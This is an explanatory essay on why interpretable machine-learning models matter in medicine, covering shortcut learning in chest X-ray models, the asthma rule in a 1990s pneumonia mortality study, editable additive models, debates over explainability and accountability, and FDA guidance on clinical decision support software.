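# Why interpretable models matter: trust, fixing systematic errors, exploratory analysis and architecture research

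## What does it mean to interpret a model, and what does a test score leave out?

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a chest X-ray into a probability of pneumonia. Nobody writes this rule by hand. A training procedure starts with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the outputs fit a large set of examples that people have labeled with the right answers. Many of today's models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple calculations. A network that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained on chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had 6,963,081 parameters, which is small by current standards.

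Developers usually judge a trained model by its test score. They hold back part of the labelled examples during training, run the finished model on them and measure how well its outputs match the labels. The held-back examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so the score estimates performance on more data of the same kind. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that calculating such a score requires only the model's outputs and the labels. Anyone can therefore do it without knowing how the model works. A model is called a black box when people cannot follow its workings, either because they are too complicated or because the model's owner keeps them secret.

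Interpreting a model means finding out how it turns inputs into outputs, not just measuring how often it is right. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", while Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, extend the term to include insights into the data as well as the model.

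### Two models with the same score

Suppose 500 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a disease. One scanner prints a small mark in the corner of its images, and because it is on the ward with the sickest patients, the mark appears on 450 of the diseased images and 50 of the healthy ones. Two models each get 90% of the images right. The lung model bases its output on the lungs. The mark model ignores the lungs and outputs "diseased" whenever the mark is there, so it is right on the 450 diseased images with a mark and the 450 healthy images without one.

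Then another hospital buys both models, and its scanners mark every image. The mark model labels every patient "diseased", so on a balanced set of cases it is right half the time. The lung model stays at 90%, assuming that lungs look much the same at both hospitals. The original test could not have revealed this problem, because the held-back images carried the mark in the same proportions as the training images. Researchers call a cue like the mark a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the model is meant to detect.

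A tester who suspected the mark could have told the models apart without looking inside either, by scoring only the 100 images where mark and disease disagree. The mark model gets all 100 wrong, and the lung model gets about 10 wrong if its errors are unrelated to the mark. But someone has to think of the mark first and record it for every image. Average scores can also hide other weaknesses. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) found that chest X-ray models tend to do worse on patients whose earlier records already made the finding likely.

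The scanner mark is invented, but Zech and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect.) A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone and 0.815 at the third system, in Indiana. Heat maps of a network trained to name the hospital highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, though most other regions of an image were also enough to identify the hospital.

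To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was to blame, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. With a rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 even though the model did worse in Indiana, where its AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

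Testing at other hospitals would have caught this problem, but it does not catch every problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since doctors everywhere use this treatment, such a model might score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

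Models that take text along with images can have the same weakness in another form. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the pictures from multiple-choice medical questions. On one benchmark, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell only from 80.89% to 67.56%. On 175 questions for which clinicians had agreed that the picture was indispensable, it still got 37.71% right without it, where guessing gives 20%. The experiment tested the models' behaviour and did not interpret them. It established that something other than the image was helping, but Gu and colleagues could only conjecture that this was memorised questions or diagnoses that are common in the training data.

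### Readable models and later explanations

One way to find out what a model depends on is to choose a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read its whole rule. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give as examples short lists of if-then rules and additive models. An additive model has the form

g(y) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ),

where each x is one input variable, such as age or blood pressure, each s is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect, and g is a fixed function that converts the predicted quantity to the scale on which the curves add up. Had the mark model been a rule list, it would have consisted of "if marked, then diseased; otherwise healthy", and a radiologist would have thrown it out at a glance. Lipton cautions that no family of models is readable as such. A rule list can run to an unwieldy length, and the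 inputs have to mean something on their own. Single pixels don't, which makes this route hard for images.

The alternative is to train whatever model performs best, then apply a separate method to explain its behaviour, which is called post hoc explanation. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a trade-off in which readable models provide exact explanations but may lose accuracy, while post hoc methods don't affect accuracy but give only approximate explanations. Marcinkevičs and Vogt, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, doubt that readable models must be less accurate, and write that on many datasets there may be no loss.

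Four post hoc tools come up often. An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. When drawn over an image, it is called a saliency map. For the mark model, a good saliency map would highlight the corner. A common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Lipton warns that the result holds only locally, so moving one pixel may produce a very different map. Some methods score named concepts instead of pixels. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses one of these and reports that "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, was among the top concepts when a model sorted normal from abnormal chest X-rays.

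A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from the numbers a model's layers compute. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes at successive depths of a network pre-trained on medical images and text, and trained each to predict a collapsed lung. The last probe did nearly as well on images without a chest drain (AUC 0.812) as on images with one (0.840). Yet the probes' confidence in the later layers differed between the two groups, which Pedersen and colleagues take as a sign of a shortcut. The evidence is suggestive at best, since three of the five images they checked by eye contained a drain that the automatic labels had missed.

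A more basic limit of probes is that they detect information that is present, whether or not the model uses it. The lung model's layers might contain a trace of the scanner mark that never affects its output, and a probe would still detect it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) therefore considers probing weak evidence for causal conclusions. Ablation, in which researchers remove or disable a component and see what changes, is better suited to finding causes. Disabling whatever responds to the mark would ruin the mark model's performance but leave the lung model's intact.

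A sparse autoencoder is for cases in which nobody knows in advance what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of a great many. As *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it joins two older ideas, the autoencoder, which compresses data and restores it, and dictionary learning, which builds each data point from a few entries in a large stock. In a typical version, training minimises

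‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where a is the original activity, â its reconstruction and the f's are the feature strengths. The penalty λ pushes most of them to zero. The hope is that each surviving internal feature, a pattern of activity that stands for something, is easy for a person to name. A name is still a guess, and in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) validating the description is a separate step after taking the network apart and describing the parts.

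### The argument from incompleteness

The scanner mark illustrates a general argument that Doshi-Velez and Kim made in 2017. They argued that people need interpretation when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. Training optimizes only the objective that somebody wrote down, such as agreement with the labels on these images. The hospital wants more than that, including correct answers on images from other scanners and from future patients.

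Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position and include it in their calculations, but they can't do this for something they forgot to specify. Collecting another 10,000 X-rays from the first hospital would give a very precise estimate of the mark model's 90% score, but it wouldn't address the model's reliance on the mark.

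They give five situations in which a test score leaves out part of what people want from a model. Scientists want knowledge, and no formula states what counts as knowledge. Safety engineers cannot list every way in which a complex system might fail. Notions of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and some biases become apparent only afterwards. A system may also be optimised for a proxy, as when a clinical system targets cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may each be well defined without it being clear how much of one to give up for the other.

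The argument shows that a score can leave something out, but not that interpretation supplies what is missing. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the gaps visible. Lipton mentions another approach, writing richer objectives so that less is missing. Researchers still dispute whether interpretation is worth the effort compared with more testing or retraining.

Sometimes a test score is enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim say a model does not need to be interpreted when its errors have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem thoroughly and validated the system in real use. Their examples are ad servers, sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not make interpretation necessary. Validation in real use requires much more than a test score, which is all the mark model had. In *When do we need interpretability?*,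 the statistician Roger Peng (2017) adds that the low-stakes case can change quickly. Nobody cares how Netflix picks a film as long as they like it, but once something goes wrong, somebody has to work out why.

### What people want from it, and who acts

Lipton reviewed the literature and found five aims behind interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust can mean different things. If it means confidence that the model is usually right, a high test score is enough and interpretation has no purpose. It can also mean knowing on which cases the model is right, and whether it fails where a human would have succeeded. Those who want causality hope to find hypotheses about the world that scientists can then test. Transferability is about performance after conditions change, and Lipton's example is a pneumonia model that rated asthma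 patients as lower-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker more than a bare output, such as similar past cases. Fairness is an aim because accuracy gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate.

Lipton complained that these aims sometimes conflict, and that papers called a method interpretable without saying which aim it served. A plausible explanation that reassures a user may misdescribe the model, leaving a developer who is looking for a bug worse off than with no explanation. Lipton asked anyone claiming interpretability to give a specific definition and evidence that the method meets it. Ten years later, Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar point in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), asking researchers to state who can act on a finding and how.

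Four reasons for interpreting a model each matter to a fairly clear group of people. Clinicians need to decide when to trust an output and who is responsible for the decision. Developers want to find and remove systematic errors, which are mistakes with a common cause that a model repeats on a describable group of inputs. Scientists hope to discover unnoticed structure in data, and network designers hope to build better networks. Orgad and colleagues group the audiences somewhat differently, and the last column of the table below adds the reason that best fits each of their audiences.

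| Audience in Orgad and colleagues | Example of an action | What they need | Closest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Clean up training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; ways to change behaviour | Removing systematic errors; network design |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | Removing systematic errors |
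| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Check the reasoning; adjust their workflow | Explanations in the terms of their field | Trust; discovery |
| End users | Accept or override an output | A plain rationale; controls for steering the model | Trust |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance and transparency | Summaries of the whole system | Trust and accountability |

The table has no row for scientists or network designers, but Orgad and colleagues discuss both. They give an example of discovery from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to grandmasters. They also hope that knowing what a network computes can replace some of the trial and error designers now use to improve architectures.

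The audiences also differ in how much time they have and how much of the model they need to understand. A doctor at the bedside needs the reason for one output quickly, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that a scientist may have days to study general patterns. A clinician might disregard one result after seeing a single saliency map with a bright corner, but the developer of the mark model has to find out that the same corner decides all 1,000 results.

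## Why was the most accurate pneumonia model kept away from patients?

In the 1990s, a research project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. It aimed to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight prediction methods. They had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died there. Each record held 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. They trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen records and tested them on the other 4,352. Doctors might send home patients who were predicted to survive, so Cooper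 and colleagues counted how many of those patients had died. Of the roughly 30% of patients that each model ranked as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% had died.

According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the neural network was nevertheless the most accurate model. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project and returned to it two decades later. On these records, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and converts the total to a probability. On a second set of patients, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The original team still judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

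The second gap exaggerates how much accuracy they gave up. Its figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, where Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) predicted deaths, severe complications and emergencies among 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home. Their logistic regression scored 0.774 after training on all 1,601 training cases but 0.829 with only 800, and they suspected that its method of selecting variables had hurt its performance. A set of if-then rules reached 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. But the rule-based models in the 1997 study contained 204 rules on average, too many for a doctor to take in as a whole.

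### A rule that was true of the records

The rules alerted the team to a problem. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that produced them. A typical rule rated patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

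The rule described the records correctly, although doctors would expect the opposite. When people with asthma arrived with pneumonia, hospitals usually put them straight into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. None of the 46 variables recorded who had gone to intensive care, so the training procedure could only link the lower death rate to asthma.

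Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of pneumonia patients overall. The records show only the 5% death rate, because the hospitals treated all of the asthma patients intensively. A model trained on the records therefore rates asthma patients as safer than average. If doctors follow the model and send these patients home without intensive care, 25% of them die.

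Testing on held-back records could not have revealed this. Cooper and colleagues drew their test patients at random from the same admissions, so the asthma patients among them had received the same care and survived just as often. A model that output 5% for them would score better than one that output 25%, the number that matters for the decision. The records already came from 78 hospitals, and as with the chest tubes, adding more would not help if doctors everywhere give the same treatment. Caruana (2017) later gave an audience the example of a model trained on a million patients with a test AUC of 0.95, and argued that nobody should use it until a human expert could understand and edit it.

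The intensive-care explanation is an inference. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact, but *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect it. The paper adds that asthma patients may also have received care earlier.

### Why the team did not repair the network

The asthma problem by itself was fixable. The team could have retrained the network without asthma patients, removed the asthma variable or relabelled those patients as deaths. In the logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, they only had to change one weight from negative to zero or positive.

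The researchers worried about patterns they had not found. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody could have seen this by reading its roughly 600 weights. Because the network was more accurate than the rules, it might also have learned harmful patterns that the rules had missed.

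Caruana and colleagues reason that since the rules contained the asthma pattern, the network must have learned it too, but they report no direct check. A researcher could have run the same patient through the network twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the outputs. Testing all 46 variables this way would have been quick. Testing combinations would have been harder, because 46 variables form 1,035 pairs and the effect of switching one variable in a neural network can differ from patient to patient.

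### Reading one patient's risk

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with an additive model that also allows for pairs of variables:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the probability of death, b is a baseline and the fᵢ are the single-variable curves of an ordinary additive model. Each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two variables, which people can view as a heat map. The function g converts a probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training fits the single-variable curves first, then searches for pairs that account for the remaining errors. The final model had 46 single-variable terms and 10 pairs.

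One of the pairs is age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A single age curve plus a fixed adjustment for cancer could not represent both trends.

Consider an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5 °C. The baseline is about −2.20, which corresponds to a 10% risk. The age curve adds 0.35 at 86, and a fever that high adds at least a full point, say 1.00. If everything else contributes nothing, then

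−2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.85,

and the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. Now suppose the patient also has asthma and that the asthma term is −0.30, a number made up for this example. The total falls to −1.15 and the risk to 24%. A doctor looking at the list of contributions would see at once that asthma had made a very sick patient look safer, and could set the term to zero, which brings the risk back to 30%.

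Deleting a term this way has little effect on the rest of the model, because Caruana and colleagues centre every term so that its contributions average zero over the training patients. The baseline keeps the average prediction in line with the observed death rate.

Caruana and colleagues' model had learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected that the cause was again earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before changing either term.

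Some oddities came from how the hospitals recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently treated those rates as normal, and the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. Patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, which suggests doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked well.

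The age curve jumped at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues thought retirement and the changes in insurance and activity that come with it might explain the first jump. They considered two explanations for the second, a change in how doctors treat the very old and a quirk of the model. The curve shows exactly how the model uses age, but not which of these explanations is true.

### Editing a curve

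Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program that lets experts redraw such curves on screen. (GAM stands for generalized additive model.) They tried it on a model of the same pneumonia data, discussing each change with a physician.

In their version of the model, the predicted chance of death rose by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. That could make patients just below the jump look safer than they were, so the team replaced it with a straight line from 81 to 87. Past 100, the predicted risk fell to about that of someone 30 years younger. The drop might have been chance, since few patients were that old, or people who live that long might be unusually good at recovering. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old patients on such weak evidence, so the team levelled the curve there. They also set the asthma term to zero, but noted that the right value might be higher.

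The program shows how each edit changes the model's performance. Levelling the curve for the oldest patients lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two of them who had survived. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, as one would expect at that age.

These numbers measure how well an edited model predicts outcomes in the old records, where the asthma rule predicts well. Removing the rule may well lower the test score while making the model safer for deciding admissions. The reason for an edit therefore has to come from outside the data. Here it came from the physician's knowledge, which can also be wrong.

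Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model disagreed about how far to go in editing it. One preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected trends, which felt more objective than changing it by hand. Another liked the program but worried that anyone could "add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer records every edit and lets users undo it, but Wang, Kale and colleagues concede that this does not guarantee protection against bias or deliberate manipulation.

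Correlated variables are a further difficulty. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing one and retraining the model changes the curves of the others. If the asthma variable were removed, for example, wheezing or chronic lung disease might take over part of its effect. Editing the asthma curve after training avoids that shift, but any part of the effect already in the other curves remains.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

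Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people rarely have to choose between accuracy and readability when modeling high-stakes problems with tabular data (data arranged in named columns). Caruana and colleagues provide some evidence on two such problems. For the second, they trained models on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, and tested them on another 100,823.

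| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

Random forests and LogitBoost combine many models, typically decision trees, and are hard to read. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The comparison doesn't include the old neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, the same as the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also describes the new model as being as accurate as the best of the old networks.

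Logistic regression's lower accuracy on the pneumonia data seems to have come mostly from how its inputs were prepared, rather than from its being readable. Medical experts had divided continuous variables into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression. The 1990s team had to choose between accuracy and readability because the readable models they had were cruder.

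The readmission result is weaker support for Rudin. That model had 3,956 input variables and more than 4,000 terms, and nobody is going to study that many curves. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. This explains individual predictions, but a rule like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among thousands of others. They were also comparing their own method with the alternatives available in 2015.

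Researchers also dispute how much a small loss of accuracy matters. Cooper and colleagues calculated in 1997 that it would take about 450,000 patients on average to show a statistically reliable difference between logistic regression and the other models. In their 2005 study, they put more weight on small gains. They estimated that each percentage-point reduction in admissions of pneumonia patients from American emergency departments would save about $89 million a year, and concluded that better predictive models were well worth seeking.

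The pneumonia data support Rudin's claim, since a readable model matched or beat every model it was compared with. But two hospital datasets cannot show that conflicts between accuracy and readability are rare in general, and they provide no evidence about images.

### Was the prediction target at fault?

One could object that the problem was what the models predicted, not their opacity. Doctors needed to know who would die if sent home, but the models predicted who would die in hospital, with the care provided there. A fully readable model trained to predict the same thing learned the same dangerous pattern as the others.

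The project's researchers knew about the mismatch. Ambrosino and colleagues listed it as a limitation and named their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "home" and "hospital". Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume patients with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, an assumption that fails for asthma patients.

So the objection is right about where the error came from, but correcting the target is difficult. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the cleanest data, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because some very sick people would be sent home. The 2005 study included patients whom doctors had chosen to treat at home, which helps only partly. At one setting, its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of those 394 had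 a dire outcome. But following the network would have changed the decision for 132 of them, who had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home.

Because the target can't be fixed completely, somebody has to find the groups for which it misleads, and a readable model makes that easier. The errors are easiest to spot when care has reversed the apparent effect of a disease, as with asthma. If treatment had only hidden part of the danger, shrinking the disease's contribution from +0.8 to +0.2, the model would still show the disease raising risk, as doctors expect, and they would probably miss the error.

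Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial that could detect this kind of harm without anyone inspecting the model. Researchers would give the model's predictions to a random group of doctors, withhold them from the rest, and compare how the two groups' patients fared. But patients in the trial would be exposed to any error not caught beforehand, and the 1990s team was unwilling to take that risk with a network it could not inspect.

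## Does accountability in medicine require a model that gives reasons?

Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a decision and may face consequences if the answer is poor. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that a model is a tool with no moral responsibility, so the accountable party is always a person or an organisation. What they need to know about the model depends on who they have to answer to.

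Suppose a hospital runs software that checks patients' records for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software flags a man recovering from surgery, and the doctor on duty starts him on strong antibiotics. The man turns out not to have had sepsis, and the drugs damage his kidneys.

To justify the treatment, the doctor has to show that acting on the alert was reasonable. For that, she needs the patient's signs and test results, and she needs to know how often such alerts are right for patients like him. An explanation of the alert might list heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis, as the inputs that contributed most. Seeing heart rate on the list could remind her that pain after surgery also raises it, but she could not learn from the explanation how often the alert is right.

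To contest the decision, the patient needs to know that software played a part, which of his data it used and whether any of them were wrong. An explanation of the single output is most useful here. If it lists a high result from a lactate test he never had, the laboratory has probably mixed up two patients' samples. But the alert was only one part of the doctor's decision. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, also argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

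To decide whether the product should be on sale, a regulator needs error rates for different groups of patients, a description of the training and test data, and evidence of what happens when hospitals use the software. An explanation of one alert is almost no help with this decision, although explanations of thousands of alerts might reveal that the model relies on a shortcut.

To decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer should have acted differently, a court needs records of which version of the software was running, what data it received and what it displayed. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability narrowly, as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of the model. With those records, an expert can run the software again. Shen notes that a model with fixed random settings always produces the same output from the same input,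 so the expert could also correct the lactate value and see whether the alert still sounds. The expert can do this without understanding how the model works, though nobody can rerun the doctor's judgement in the same way.

### The case for reasons

The demand for reasons comes from what people expect of human experts. In 1983, the computer scientist William Swartout wrote that a physician who consults an expert may ask whether the expert considered some factor, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. He wanted programs that give medical advice to meet the same standard.

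Reasons let outsiders judge a decision on its merits and hold experts responsible for avoidable errors. They also offer some protection against arbitrary power, because a patient who is refused treatment without a reason cannot tell whether the refusal was fair or careless. This matters especially when treatment is scarce. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

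### London's reply

The ethicist Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine itself often does not meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They could justify using these drugs because patients got better. Doctors also adjust treatments for age or other illnesses in ways that colleagues may find as hard to inspect as a neural network. Shen similarly argues that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

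London added that treatments backed by plausible reasons have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers expected vitamins to help people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped one trial early because those taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" and concluded that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk unless some other benefit makes up for it.

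He would instead treat a model much like a drug. Regulators would limit it to the decisions for which developers had validated it. Before deployment, researchers would compare it with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. On this view, the mistake would have been to use the asthma rule for a decision nobody had validated it for.

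In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls London's argument a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Few models meet those standards. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) reports that researchers rarely study how useful a model is once hospitals deploy it, and that the final check is usually a test on outside data. London wanted trials too, so this is a criticism of current practice more than of his argument. But it means many hospitals cannot yet offer the justification he has in mind.

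Models also differ from drugs in that their inputs vary between hospitals, depending on the scanners, the record system and the habits of the staff, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere. This makes trials of models less informative. The same article therefore proposes that hospitals validate models locally and repeatedly.

Another difficulty is that London's restriction on use would prevent harm only if someone had already noticed that a model was unsuitable for a decision. The pneumonia researchers noticed the danger to asthma patients only because they could read a rule.

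His reply works best for the doctor and the regulator. A doctor who prescribes lithium can tell a patient that it has helped people with the same condition, which justifies the prescription without explaining how the drug works. She could defend acting on the sepsis alert in the same way if, say, 40 of every 100 alerts were right and early treatment saved enough lives. That defence doesn't help the patient with the mixed-up sample, because although the figure may be correct, his alert was wrong for a reason that somebody could have found in his record.

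### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current methods can supply such reasons. They review the main techniques and describe how failures of these techniques can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. Until suitable methods exist, they would rely on rigorous internal and external validation, and they caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

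Post hoc explanations only approximate the model they explain. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports on a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues, who describe such an explanation as a readable function fitted to the black box's outputs. If the function matches those outputs for 95% of patients, a court case could involve one of the other 5%, for whom the explanation doesn't match what the model produced.

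Even an accurate explanation may not justify a model's prediction. Suppose a saliency map highlights the lower left lung of a patient with pneumonia. The model might have responded to the infection or to a monitoring wire over the same spot, and a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was the infection. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may also mistake the correlations in an explanation for causes.

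The maps also often miss the diseased area. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common conditions in chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists, and the researchers concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. The maps may still have represented the model accurately, since the model itself could have relied on the wrong part of the image. In either case, a doctor can't use a map that misses the disease to justify a diagnosis.

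Defenders of explanation reply that validation also has gaps. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) accepts some of the criticisms but calls explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control", which it says clinical validation alone cannot prevent. A later version calls it only "a useful tool". The chest tubes are an example of one gap in validation. HealthExec also reported on a study that found signs of shortcuts even in the model that did better on outside data.

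*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that any explanation people can understand must leave out most of a model with millions of parameters. It also quotes the reply that the ideal gas law is a simplification too, yet still helps people understand real gases. The comparison only partly holds, because physicists know under what conditions the gas law fails, while doctors usually don't know when a saliency map does.

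Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is much weaker against models that are interpretable by design. Such models are a realistic choice for a sepsis alert based on vital signs and laboratory results, but not for X-rays. Experiments are needed to test whether doctors make better decisions with them.

### When American law asks for a reviewable basis

Many countries have put a right to explanation into law, but *The Right to Explanation in AI* finds that they differ on what kind of explanation is due, why and to whom. In the United States, explanation matters mainly for deciding whether software is a medical device, and so whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it as one. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in December 2016. The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it published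 on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. As FDA sets out, software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
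4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but did not adequately disclose which inputs it used, how the cases were distributed or which key variables influenced a recommendation. FDA therefore counts it as a device. The key variables would help explain a single output, but most of the missing information concerns data and validation, which London and Ghassemi and colleagues also consider more important than such explanations.

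Under this interpretation, a sepsis alert is a device no matter how well it explains its output. FDA's reasons are that the alert provides a specific diagnostic output and supports urgent decisions, which leave a doctor too little time to review the basis for it. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth this year, but still did not define which decisions are too urgent. Software that analyses X-rays fails the first condition, so a better explanation would not change its status either.

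The American test thus makes a reviewable explanation an alternative to device regulation. The agency can let a doctor check a recommendation herself if she has the time and information to do so. Otherwise, the agency oversees the product. The test neither requires a device to give reasons nor entitles patients to them.

### What European patients can ask for

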